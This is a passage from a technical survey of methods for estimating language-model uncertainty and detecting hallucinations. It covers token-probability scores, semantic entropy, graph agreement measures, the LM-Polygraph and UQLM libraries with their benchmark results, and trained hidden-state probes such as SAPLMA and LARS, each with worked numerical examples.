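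MSP penalises length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, so this answer looks slightly riskier than the three-token one, although none of its tokens was less likely than 0.9. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/L)

A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty. The three-token answer has a perplexity of 1.41 and the ten-token answer only 1.11. But averaging over tokens can hide a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the year has a probability of 0.1, perplexity is only 1.13. Some libraries therefore also offer the minimum token probability, which is 0.1 here.

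These scores ignore the tokens that the generator could have written instead. Token entropy includes them:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. Entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) if one alternative has the remaining 0.5, but 2.65 nats if 50 alternatives have 0.01 each. MSP and perplexity are the same in both cases. Mean token entropy averages H over all positions in the answer.

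With all token scores, a false statement early in an answer can also make later errors look certain, because the probability of each token depends on the text before it. If the generator gets a date wrong, for instance, it may then give a high probability to a wrong age for the composer because that age fits the date.

### Semantic entropy

Another way to measure uncertainty is to have the generator answer the same question several times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose ten samples for the question about Sibelius's symphonies contain "Seven" four times, "He composed seven" three times, "Eight" twice and "Nine" once. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.28 nats, but part of that comes from "Seven" and "He composed seven" being counted separately even though they give the same number.

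Semantic entropy removes this part by grouping the answers by meaning. An entailment classifier compares them in pairs, and two answers join the same cluster if each entails the other. The score is the entropy of the clusters, where p(C) is the share of answers in cluster C:

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

The ten answers form clusters of 7, 2 and 1:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

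The entropy of ten answers is highest when no two agree, at ln 10, or 2.30. Dividing the entropy by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.65.

Now suppose all ten answers are "Eight", which is wrong. There is one cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would get the same score. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because the generator is consistently wrong. Agnimo and colleagues tested how closely the results of uncertainty estimators correspond to hallucination labels.

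Semantic entropy is also computed per question, so every answer to the same question gets the same score. In the 7–2–1 example, "Seven" and "Nine" both get 0.80, although many more of the samples support "Seven".

This version needs only the text of the sampled answers. The original version (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) also uses their sequence probabilities, added up within each cluster. Semantic entropy probes are trained probes that estimate the value from hidden states, without sampling.

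### Graph measures of agreement

Graph measures use the degree of similarity between answers, whereas clustering only records whether two answers mean the same. They start from a table S in which S_ij is the similarity between answers i and j, from 0 to 1. The similarity can come from an entailment classifier or from the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined.

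The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all K answers, including itself. The degree-matrix score is based on the average similarity:

U_deg = 1 − (sum of all S_ij) / K²

If answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the 7–2–1 example gives a sum of 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 and a score of 1 − 54/100 = 0.46. The degrees can also score individual answers. Each "seven" has a degree of 7 and "nine" has a degree of 1, so "nine" is the least trustworthy.

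Two other measures use the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the answers are connected:

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

D is the diagonal matrix of degrees and I is the identity matrix. L has as many zero eigenvalues as there are separate clusters. Summing max(0, 1 − λ) over all eigenvalues λ of L therefore gives a cluster count that can be fractional when answers partly agree.

Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues. They give each answer a position v_j, with similar answers close together, and the score measures how far the positions lie from their centre v̄:

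U_ecc = √( Σ ‖v_j − v̄‖² )

The next table applies the measures to three sets of ten answers, again with similarities of exactly 0 or 1.

| Measure | Clusters of 7, 2, 1 | Clusters of 8, 1, 1 | Ten identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Degree matrix | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

In this simplified case, the two measures based on eigenvalues and eigenvectors depend only on the number of clusters, so they do not reflect the stronger agreement in the 8–1–1 set. In practice, similarities fall between 0 and 1, and the two measures can distinguish such sets. None of the measures can distinguish ten identical wrong answers from ten identical right ones.

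### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales released in 2023, uses repeated answers to check a longer text sentence by sentence. The generator writes N further answers to the same prompt. In the version with an entailment model, the score of sentence r_i is its average probability of contradicting the samples S_n:

score(r_i) = (1/N) Σ p_contradict(r_i, S_n)

Suppose the answer is "Sibelius composed seven symphonies. He finished the last one in 1926." All ten samples give seven symphonies, but eight of them give a date other than 1926. The first sentence scores close to 0 and the second about 0.8, so a reader can see that the second is the one to doubt.

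Other versions replace the entailment model with word overlap, BERTScore (which compares numerical representations of words), or multiple-choice questions about the text.

The developers also tested scores based on token probabilities, which they got by running one language model's texts through a second, proxy model. Vashurin and colleagues object that the proxy might have written something quite different, so its probabilities give a biased picture of how well such scores work.

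### Weighting by relevance and by claim

SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", gives more weight to the words that carry the meaning. Its token-level part, TokenSAR, removes one token at a time and measures how much the meaning of the text changes. Tokens that change it more get higher weights w, and the weights add up to 1:

TokenSAR = −Σ w_l ln p_l

Suppose an answer consists of "composed", "eight" and "symphonies", with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If "composed" has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.9, TokenSAR is 0.19. If "eight" has the probability of 0.4 instead, TokenSAR rises to 0.75. Perplexity is 1.46 in both cases, so it can't distinguish uncertainty about the verb from uncertainty about the number.

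The full SAR method also samples several answers. It raises each sample's probability by an amount that depends on how similar the other samples are to it and how probable they are, then averages the negative logarithms of the raised probabilities. This has much the same purpose as the clusters in semantic entropy, but it gives partial weight to answers that partly agree.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) scores single claims within a longer answer. For each token of the claim, it takes the most likely alternatives and replaces the token with each in turn. An entailment classifier then decides whether the changed text entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. CCP discards the alternatives that do neither:

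CCP(token) = probability of the entailing options / probability of the entailing and contradicting options

The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' CCP values. Suppose that in "Sibelius finished his Seventh Symphony in 1924", the model gave "1924" a probability of 0.5, "March" 0.3 and "1926" 0.1. The calculation leaves out "March" because it would have started a different kind of statement, not contradicted the year. The CCP of "1924" is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. If the probabilities of "March" and "1926" were swapped, CCP would fall to 0.63, while the plain token probability would still be 0.5.

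### The generator's own assessment

The remaining methods prompt the model to assess its own answer. With P(True), the user asks the model whether the answer is true and calculates the uncertainty as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to "True". Without access to token probabilities, the user can repeat the prompt and count how often the model replies "True".

An even simpler method is to prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, either with the answer or in a second turn. In some variants, the model gives several guesses with a confidence for each, or uses a phrase such as "almost certain", which a fixed table converts to a number. Stated confidence works with any chat model, but the number is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

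### LM-Polygraph

Research groups published these methods separately, with different code and different tests. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced an open-source Python library that brings them together, along with a benchmark for comparing them. The method list for version 0.5.0 of LM-Polygraph has 37 entries, 28 of them white-box in the library's broad sense. It sorts the methods into five families:

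- information-based methods, such as MSP, perplexity and token entropy;
- meaning-diversity methods, such as semantic entropy, SAR and the graph measures;
- reflexive methods, meaning P(True) and stated confidence;
- ensembles, which compare the predictions of several trained models;
- density-based methods.

The last two families need training data. Density-based methods estimate how unusual an input is compared with familiar examples. The Mahalanobis distance, the simplest of them, uses the hidden state h(x) of the new case, and the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states for the examples:

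U_MD = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

For a single number instead of a long list, a mean of 5, a variance of 4 and a new value of 11 give (11 − 5)² / 4 = 9. A relative version subtracts the distance to a large general collection of text, so a case counts as unusual only if it is unusual for the task. Unlike trained probes, these methods are fitted on example texts without labels of right and wrong. They are suited to finding unfamiliar questions, but a generator can still make mistakes on familiar ones.

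The library can load an open model or connect to an online service. Methods such as perplexity also work with a service if it returns token probabilities. To compare methods, a user runs the command `polygraph_eval` with a configuration file for the dataset, the name of a model and the number of questions. The example in the documentation runs Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts. Notebooks then turn the results into tables.

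LM-Polygraph can also normalise scores by linear (min-max) scaling, quantile scaling, or the binned and isotonic methods. With quantile scaling, an answer's score is the share of held-out answers that were more uncertain. An answer with median uncertainty therefore gets 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time. The binned and isotonic methods avoid this by using the measured quality of the held-out answers.

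### What the LM-Polygraph benchmark found

Vashurin and colleagues used the library to compare these methods on eleven tasks, made up of seven datasets and a biography task in four languages.

| Task | Data | Measure of answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with short answers | CoQA, TriviaQA | AlignScore |
| Multiple choice and arithmetic | MMLU, GSM8K | accuracy |
| Summaries of news articles | XSum | ROUGE-L and AlignScore |
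| Translation into English | WMT14 (French), WMT19 (German) | COMET and AlignScore |
| Biographies | English, Chinese, Arabic, Russian | GPT-4's verdict on each claim |

ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference text, and COMET is a trained model that rates translations. For questions, the researchers used AlignScore in an unusual direction, treating the generator's answer as the document and the reference as the claim. A longer answer that contains the right name therefore scores well, but "seven, the last of them finished in 1950" can also score well even if the date is wrong, because it entails "seven".

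The main experiments used two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. The next table gives PRR averaged over the four question-answering datasets, and over the summarisation and translation results.

| Method | Questions, Mistral | Questions, Stable LM | Summaries and translation, Mistral | Summaries and translation, Stable LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| CCP | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
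| SAR | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Degree matrix (entailment) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Eccentricity (entailment) | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

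For both models, MSP ties for first place on questions, although it is the simplest method in the table and needs no extra samples. Many earlier studies left it out of their comparisons. Lexical similarity, which only measures word overlap between sampled answers, also beats semantic entropy on questions. SAR does well throughout.

The best method varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. With Stable LM, the degree matrix scored highest on CoQA (0.37) and TriviaQA (0.63), MSP on MMLU's multiple-choice questions (0.52), and a hybrid of density and token probabilities on GSM8K (0.50). Repeated answers are less informative for multiple-choice questions, where the model can only pick from a few options.

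MSP also did worse on long answers than on short ones. Its PRR fell from 0.71 for answers of one or two characters to 0.26 for answers of more than 210 characters, while the degree matrix's PRR barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. The type of task changes along with length, since the shortest answers come mainly from multiple choice and the longest from other tasks.

The choice of quality measure can reverse a result. On German–English translation with Stable LM, MSP beat the degree matrix by 0.50 to 0.41 under COMET, but lost by 0.11 to 0.31 under AlignScore. The degree matrix used an entailment classifier and AlignScore is one, so the two may have similar criteria for sameness of meaning. The summarisation results are even weaker evidence because the average AlignScore of the summaries was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. Nearly all of them counted as failures, which left few good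 summaries for a detector to distinguish from bad ones.

Vashurin and colleagues also tested text-only methods on GPT-4o-mini and on chat versions of the two smaller models. Measures of agreement did best on CoQA and TriviaQA, but stated confidence did better on MMLU. With GPT-4o-mini, the method that asks for several guesses and then, in a second turn, for the confidence in each scored 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the best measure of agreement. P(True) may have done poorly in the table because the models were too small, since earlier work found that it beat MSP with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

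The researchers extracted claims from machine-written biographies of 100 people and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 97 claims in English, and on 89% in the other languages. CCP had the highest AUROC in every language, though in Chinese it reached only 0.61 and tied with P(True). On English biographies by Mistral, it reached 0.74, against 0.65 for MSP and 0.62 for P(True).

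Normalisation made the scores easier to interpret without making them better at ranking. The binned and isotonic methods had a lower squared error than linear and quantile scaling for almost every detector. Isotonic calibration changed PRR by at most 0.001 for 22 of 23 detectors. Binning was less predictable, lowering the PRR of the cluster count by 0.375 but raising that of P(True) by 0.784. P(True) probably improved because it had ranked many answers the wrong way round, and binning reversed the order by assigning each range of scores its measured quality. This improvement depends on answers of known quality, which an uncertainty method does not otherwise need.

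### UQLM

LM-Polygraph is built around research models and experiments. UQLM, from the American health company CVS Health, is aimed at developers who want a confidence score in an application. Bouchard and colleagues designed it so that one call both generates the answers and scores them. It works with any chat model that can be reached through LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more confidence in the answer.

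The package has four groups of scorers. The black-box group compares an original answer with further samples. Exact match is the share of samples identical to the original. Non-contradiction is the average probability that a sample doesn't contradict it:

NCP = (1/m) Σ (1 − p_j)

Here m is the number of samples, and p_j is the probability that the original answer and sample j contradict each other, averaged over both directions. The group also includes semantic entropy, BERTScore, and the cosine similarity between numerical representations of whole answers.

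White-box scorers use token probabilities. They include the minimum token probability, the length-normalised probability (1 divided by perplexity), P(True), and versions of semantic entropy that use token probabilities.

LLM judges score whether an answer is correct, using anything from a two-level scale to a continuous score. The generator can judge its own answer, or a panel of other models can judge it. A panel adds information from other models, so its score is not purely a measure of the generator's uncertainty.

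The ensemble is a weighted average of any of these scores:

confidence = Σ w_k s_k, with weights w_k that add up to 1

Without tuning, the ensemble combines exact match, non-contradiction and self-judgement. To tune it, the user supplies questions with correct answers, and the software searches for the weights that give the best AUROC or F1. If the user provides no grading function, the model that generated the answers grades them against the correct ones. Grading errors affect the tuned weights.

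The scores all range from 0 to 1, but that doesn't make them comparable as probabilities. For example, UQLM rescales cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so answers with a similarity of 0 receive a confidence of 0.5.

UQLM's documentation page, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describes a later, larger version of the package, 0.6.8 of November 2026. For long texts, the package splits the original answer into claims or sentences and compares each with the sampled answers. It can then delete the claims with low confidence and rebuild the text from the rest. Vashurin and colleagues had argued that sampling can't work for claims, because the samples may never mention them. The long-text scorers are open to that objection when a true but minor detail appears in only one answer.

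Without running the code, UQLM estimates whether a programming solution works, partly by checking whether sampled programs are functionally equivalent. For images, the page lists only an example notebook on multimodal uncertainty.

### Rankings in the UQLM experiments

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested the package on 1,000 questions from each of six question sets. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro generated the answers, with one original answer and 15 samples for each question. The table gives the F1 of the best scorer in each group on Gemini's answers.

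| Dataset | Type of answer | Black-box | White-box | LLM judge | Tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC | multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open | short text | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | short text | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | number | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP | number | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

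The F1 scores can be compared only within a row, because Bouchard and Chauhan treat right answers as the positive class, so F1 rises with the generator's accuracy. Gemini was right on about 70% of SVAMP questions, so a detector that accepted every answer would score 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.82. On NQ-Open, where accuracy was 28%, the same detector would score 0.44.

Semantic entropy was the best black-box scorer on four datasets and non-contradiction on the other two. The ranking of the other scorers varied considerably across datasets. Minimum token probability was the best white-box scorer on the multiple-choice and short-text sets, but length-normalised probability was best on both arithmetic sets. By AUROC, minimum token probability did very well on NQ-Open but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K. Cosine similarity had one of the better F1 scores on AI2-ARC and one of the worst on PopQA. A developer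 who chose a scorer by testing it on one kind of question could easily end up with a poor one for another kind.

Judges did worst on every dataset. On SVAMP, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, while semantic entropy had 0.88. The two models that generated the answers also served as the judges in these tests, and Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer models or other prompts may do better.

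The ensemble beat the best single scorer only on GSM8K and tied with it on two other sets. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because a user doesn't know in advance which single scorer will win. In an expanded study with four generators, also titled *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the ensemble did better, beating the best single scorer in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1.

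Filtering out answers that the best black-box scorer rated below 0.6 confidence raised accuracy on NQ-Open from 28% to 63%. The system would withhold those answers or send them to a person.

Bouchard and Chauhan chose 15 samples to make the comparison robust and note that fewer are enough in practice. This may be because each additional five samples take the same compute but improve the estimate less. If 70% of all possible answers to a question share one meaning, the typical error in estimating that share from K samples is √(0.7 × 0.3 / K), which is 0.20 for five samples, 0.14 for ten and 0.12 for fifteen. UQLM's own examples use five samples.

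### Extra model calls and text-only access

The number of extra calls to the generator differs widely between methods. In the table, K is the number of samples.

| Method | Extra generator calls | Other work | Works with a text-only API |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, perplexity, token entropy | 0 | almost none | no |
| TokenSAR | 0 | one similarity check per token | no |
| CCP | 0 | entailment checks on alternative tokens | no |
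| Density-based methods | 0 | fitting on example data | no |
| Stated confidence | 0 or 1 | none | yes |
| P(True) | 1 | none | only by repeating the prompt |
| Semantic entropy | K | entailment checks between answers | yes, if it counts answers |
| Degree matrix, eccentricity | K | similarity checks between answers | yes |
| SelfCheckGPT | K | comparison of each sentence with each sample | yes |
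| SAR | K | similarity checks between tokens and answers | no |
| LLM judges | 0, or 1 for self-judgement | one call per outside judge | yes |

Comparing the sampled answers takes computation beyond that needed to generate them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking entailment in both directions takes up to 90 runs of the classifier. Entailment classifiers are much smaller than most generators, but they still delay the answer. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against scorers based on entailment models when an application must respond quickly.

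If an API returns only text, the user can't apply any method that reads token probabilities, including MSP, CCP and SAR, which tied for first place on Mistral's answers to questions. Measures of agreement, stated confidence and judges are still available. If the API also returns token probabilities, the user can compute the scores that take little compute. Many services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, so token entropy has to be approximated from those. UQLM includes scorers that do this. Density-based methods need hidden states, so in practice they require a model whose weights the user can download.

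## Learning to predict errors from labelled answers

Perplexity, semantic entropy and similar scores use a formula that a researcher chose in advance, so signals outside the formula can't affect the score. A trained detector instead uses a classifier that learns which signals go with errors by training on answers labelled right or wrong.

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the group that later released TruthTorchLM, argues for this approach. It gives the example of a model answering that the tallest building in the world "might be Burj Khalifa". If "might" and "Burj Khalifa" both have high probabilities, a score based on token probabilities rates the answer as safe, although "might" expresses doubt. The paper also reports that Llama 2 7B was about equally accurate on TriviaQA questions about dates and about people, but gave higher probabilities to dates.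 A formula that treats all probabilities alike will therefore overestimate the reliability of wrong dates, while a classifier that receives both the words and the probabilities can correct for this.

The probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) report in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that the open model OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates". Their classifier, which uses the model's hidden states, gave the first sentence a 0.03 probability of being true and the second a 0.62 probability.

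### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell had reason to expect a model's hidden states to carry signs of truth, because a text is more likely to continue with a correction after a false sentence, such as "The sun orbits the Earth", than after a true one. A model that predicts the next words well should therefore represent the difference somewhere. It can still write false sentences because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. For example, few true endings remain once it has written "Pluto is the smallest".

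SAPLMA scores a statement in four steps:

1. The generator processes the statement.
2. The software records the hidden state of one layer at the final word. In the models that Azaria and Mitchell used, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, takes this list as its input.
4. The network returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the statement is true.

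Training changes the small network but not the generator. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the generator's 32 layers. They expected the last layer to serve mainly to predict the next token and the early layers to capture low-level features of the text. The 20th layer worked best for OPT-6.7B and the 16th for LLaMA 2 7B.

The training data consisted of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. Azaria and Mitchell made most of them from tables. For example, one row gave the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and they replaced the number with one from another row to make the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For general science, ChatGPT wrote facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

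The researchers trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with representations from BERT, an older text model, so the wording of the statements alone was little help.

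### LARS

LARS, short for "learnable response scoring", needs token probabilities but no hidden states. Its input is the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by a vector that encodes the token's probability. A text model can process these vectors alongside words. To build them, the developers divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals that each hold an equal share of the training probabilities, and assign each interval its own block of positions in the vector. With four intervals and eight positions, a probability in the second interval becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

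RoBERTa, a text model with 125 million parameters, turns the whole sequence into one score. For the training data, each generator wrote six answers per question, and GPT-3.5 labelled them right or wrong using the reference answers. Training then raises the scores of right answers and lowers those of wrong ones.

On TriviaQA answers from Llama 2 7B, LARS had an AUROC of 0.851. MARS, the best hand-designed way of weighting the same probabilities, scored 0.751, and eccentricity, which needed five sampled answers, scored 0.812. LARS dropped to 0.750 when Yaldiz and colleagues removed the probabilities from its input, and a simpler classifier that used only the probabilities scored 0.721. The gain over MARS thus came from using the words and the probabilities together.

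### Semantic entropy probes, MIND and PRISM

Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers to every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, take these samples only while preparing the training data. For each training question, they record a hidden state, sample ten answers and compute the semantic entropy. They then choose the threshold that best separates the values into a low group and a high group. If five questions have entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.4 and 1.8, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.4. A linear probe learns to predict the group from the hidden state h:

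p(high entropy) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state. It also works, slightly less well, on the state from just before the answer begins, so a system could decline a question before writing any of the answer.

No step requires knowing the right answers, but this also means that the probe, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the generator would repeat in every sample.

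MIND and PRISM also reduce the labelling work. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIND, which cuts Wikipedia articles off just before a name or other entity and lets the generator continue. It labels the continuation correct if it starts with the original entity and a hallucination if the entity doesn't appear in it. MIND therefore needs articles and hidden states but no human labels. The automatic labels are rough. If an article gives Sibelius's birthplace as "Hämeenlinna" and the generator writes "Finland", the continuation is labelled a hallucination even though both are correct. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, which needs true and false statements from one domain and a suitable prompt. It places each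 statement inside a question such as "Does the statement '…' accurately reflect the truth?" and trains an ordinary probe on the resulting hidden states. The question is meant to make these states depend more on whether the statement is true and less on its subject.

### Marking invented names and dates in long answers

SAPLMA gives one score to a whole statement, so it can't show which details of a long answer are false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trains probes that score every token as the model generates it. The probes target false entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than whole claims, because an entity occupies specific tokens. A claim usually becomes clear only at the end of a sentence, and extracting it changes the wording.

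To build the training data, the researchers gave models thousands of prompts that call for detailed answers, including requests for biographies, legal cases and references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

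The linear version of the probe computes σ(w · h + b) from each token's hidden state h, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Suppose the generator writes that Sibelius finished his last symphony in 1926, and the model splits the year into "19" and "26". If the probe gives these tokens 0.2 and 0.9, the year scores 0.9. Training at first pushes up the score of every token in a false entity, then gradually shifts to pushing up only the highest score. The shift suits this example because "19" also begins the correct year, 1924.

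A second version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the generator, to make the hidden states more informative. The table gives AUROC on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The uncertainty column shows the best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

| Test set | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
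| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The advantage is largest on long answers. It is less consistent for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA by 0.938 to 0.918, even though the probe had been trained on TriviaQA questions.

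Errors in the labels complicate the results for long answers. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If Claude makes the same kinds of mistake in the training and test data, a probe can learn to reproduce them and score higher as a result, while semantic entropy can't. The MATH result suggests that the probes learned more than Claude's labelling mistakes, because those problems involve no entities and the probes were not trained on them.

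Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for production. The LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B catches 72% of the false entities in LongFact at a threshold that also flags 10% of the correct ones. They also tried stopping the generator whenever a token's score became too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers. The method can also miss errors in which every entity is real but the relation between them is wrong, as in "*Tapiola* is a symphony by Sibelius".

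### What a probe can learn from its own dataset

Training on labelled answers gives a detector information that uncertainty methods don't get, but some of it is about the dataset more than the answers. Suppose a generator answers 90 of 100 geography questions correctly, but only 30 of 100 chemistry questions. A probe that recognises only the subject, and gives all chemistry answers one risk score and all geography answers a lower one, has an AUROC of 0.81 on this test, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within either subject. On a dataset with only chemistry questions, its AUROC would be 0.5.

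Question format can provide the same kind of shortcut. Kossen and colleagues noticed that their probes predicted semantic entropy unusually well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even from early layers. Many of these are yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers with different meanings, so a probe could do well by recognising this type of question. The version of LARS without probabilities may also have used shortcuts, since it reached 0.750 with no information about the generator's confidence.

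Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on held-out topics, but this removes only part of the problem because most of their statements follow the same few patterns. When they also tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated freely, accuracy with the 20th layer fell to 60%, from 71% on held-out topics. The best layer for these sentences, the 28th, reached only 64%. The training statements were also all affirmative. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that later researchers judged SAPLMA to have learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not beyond it.

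Zhang and colleagues investigated why a probe might fail on a new topic. For each topic in the SAPLMA data, they subtracted the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones to get the direction in which the two differ. If two topics share this direction, the cosine of the angle between their directions is 1, and a linear probe trained on one should work on the other. For cities and inventions, the cosine was only 0.25. Adding a question about whether the statement was correct raised it to 0.85, which supports the idea behind PRISM. But they chose the final wording of the question with labels from all six topics, so their test on these topics used labels from more than one domain.

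### Testing probes on unfamiliar data

Yaldiz and colleagues measured the loss for LARS by training one version on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and another on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NaturalQA, then testing both on GSM8K. The table compares their AUROC with that of TokenSAR, which needs no labels.

| Generator | LARS trained on GSM8K | LARS trained on factual questions | TokenSAR |
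|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.720 | 0.603 | 0.579 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.738 | 0.635 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.836 | 0.684 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.579 |

Training on a different task from the one tested lowered scores by 0.08 to 0.15, which removed most of the advantage over TokenSAR or reversed it. The drop depends on how different the two tasks are. The version trained on factual questions still beat TokenSAR for all five generators on WebQA, another set of short factual questions. For Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.713, compared with 0.656 for TokenSAR.

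Obeso and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with linear probes and answers of different lengths from Llama 3.1 8B. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. Short answers are much easier to label, but probes trained on them transfer less well. The main probes, trained on a mixture of long and short answers, did about as well on unseen prompts from HealthBench as on LongFact.

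Wording may also matter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested SAPLMA-style classifiers and other probes on transformed versions of their statements and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

The training target also affects how well a probe transfers to new datasets. Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which learn from correctness labels. On familiar datasets, the two differed by less than 0.03 in AUROC on average. When both were trained on several datasets and tested on another, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher for most models, but only 0.02 higher for long answers from Llama 2 70B. One explanation they offer is that uncertainty is a property of the model generating the answer, while correctness also depends on outside facts and noisy labels. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic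 entropy directly still worked better than either probe.

### Labels from the target use

Supporters of trained detectors can reply that poor transfer matters little to someone with a single application. A company that runs a chemistry assistant can label some of the assistant's answers and train a detector on them. The detector may even benefit from what would count as a shortcut in a benchmark, such as flagging a type of question that the generator often gets wrong. Azaria and Mitchell excluded this kind of training from their study, but expected it to yield much higher accuracy.

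Labelling 300 short answers at two minutes each would take a person ten hours, but the experiments don't establish that a few hundred labels are enough to train a detector from scratch. LARS beat the best hand-designed scores on TriviaQA with 1,000 labelled questions. Fewer labels can help adjust an existing probe. Azaria and Mitchell used about 74 of the sentences generated by OPT-6.7B to choose a stricter threshold for SAPLMA, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

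Long answers take more work to label because each contains many entities that have to be checked by searching. Labelled answers from one model can sometimes be used to train a probe on another. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02.

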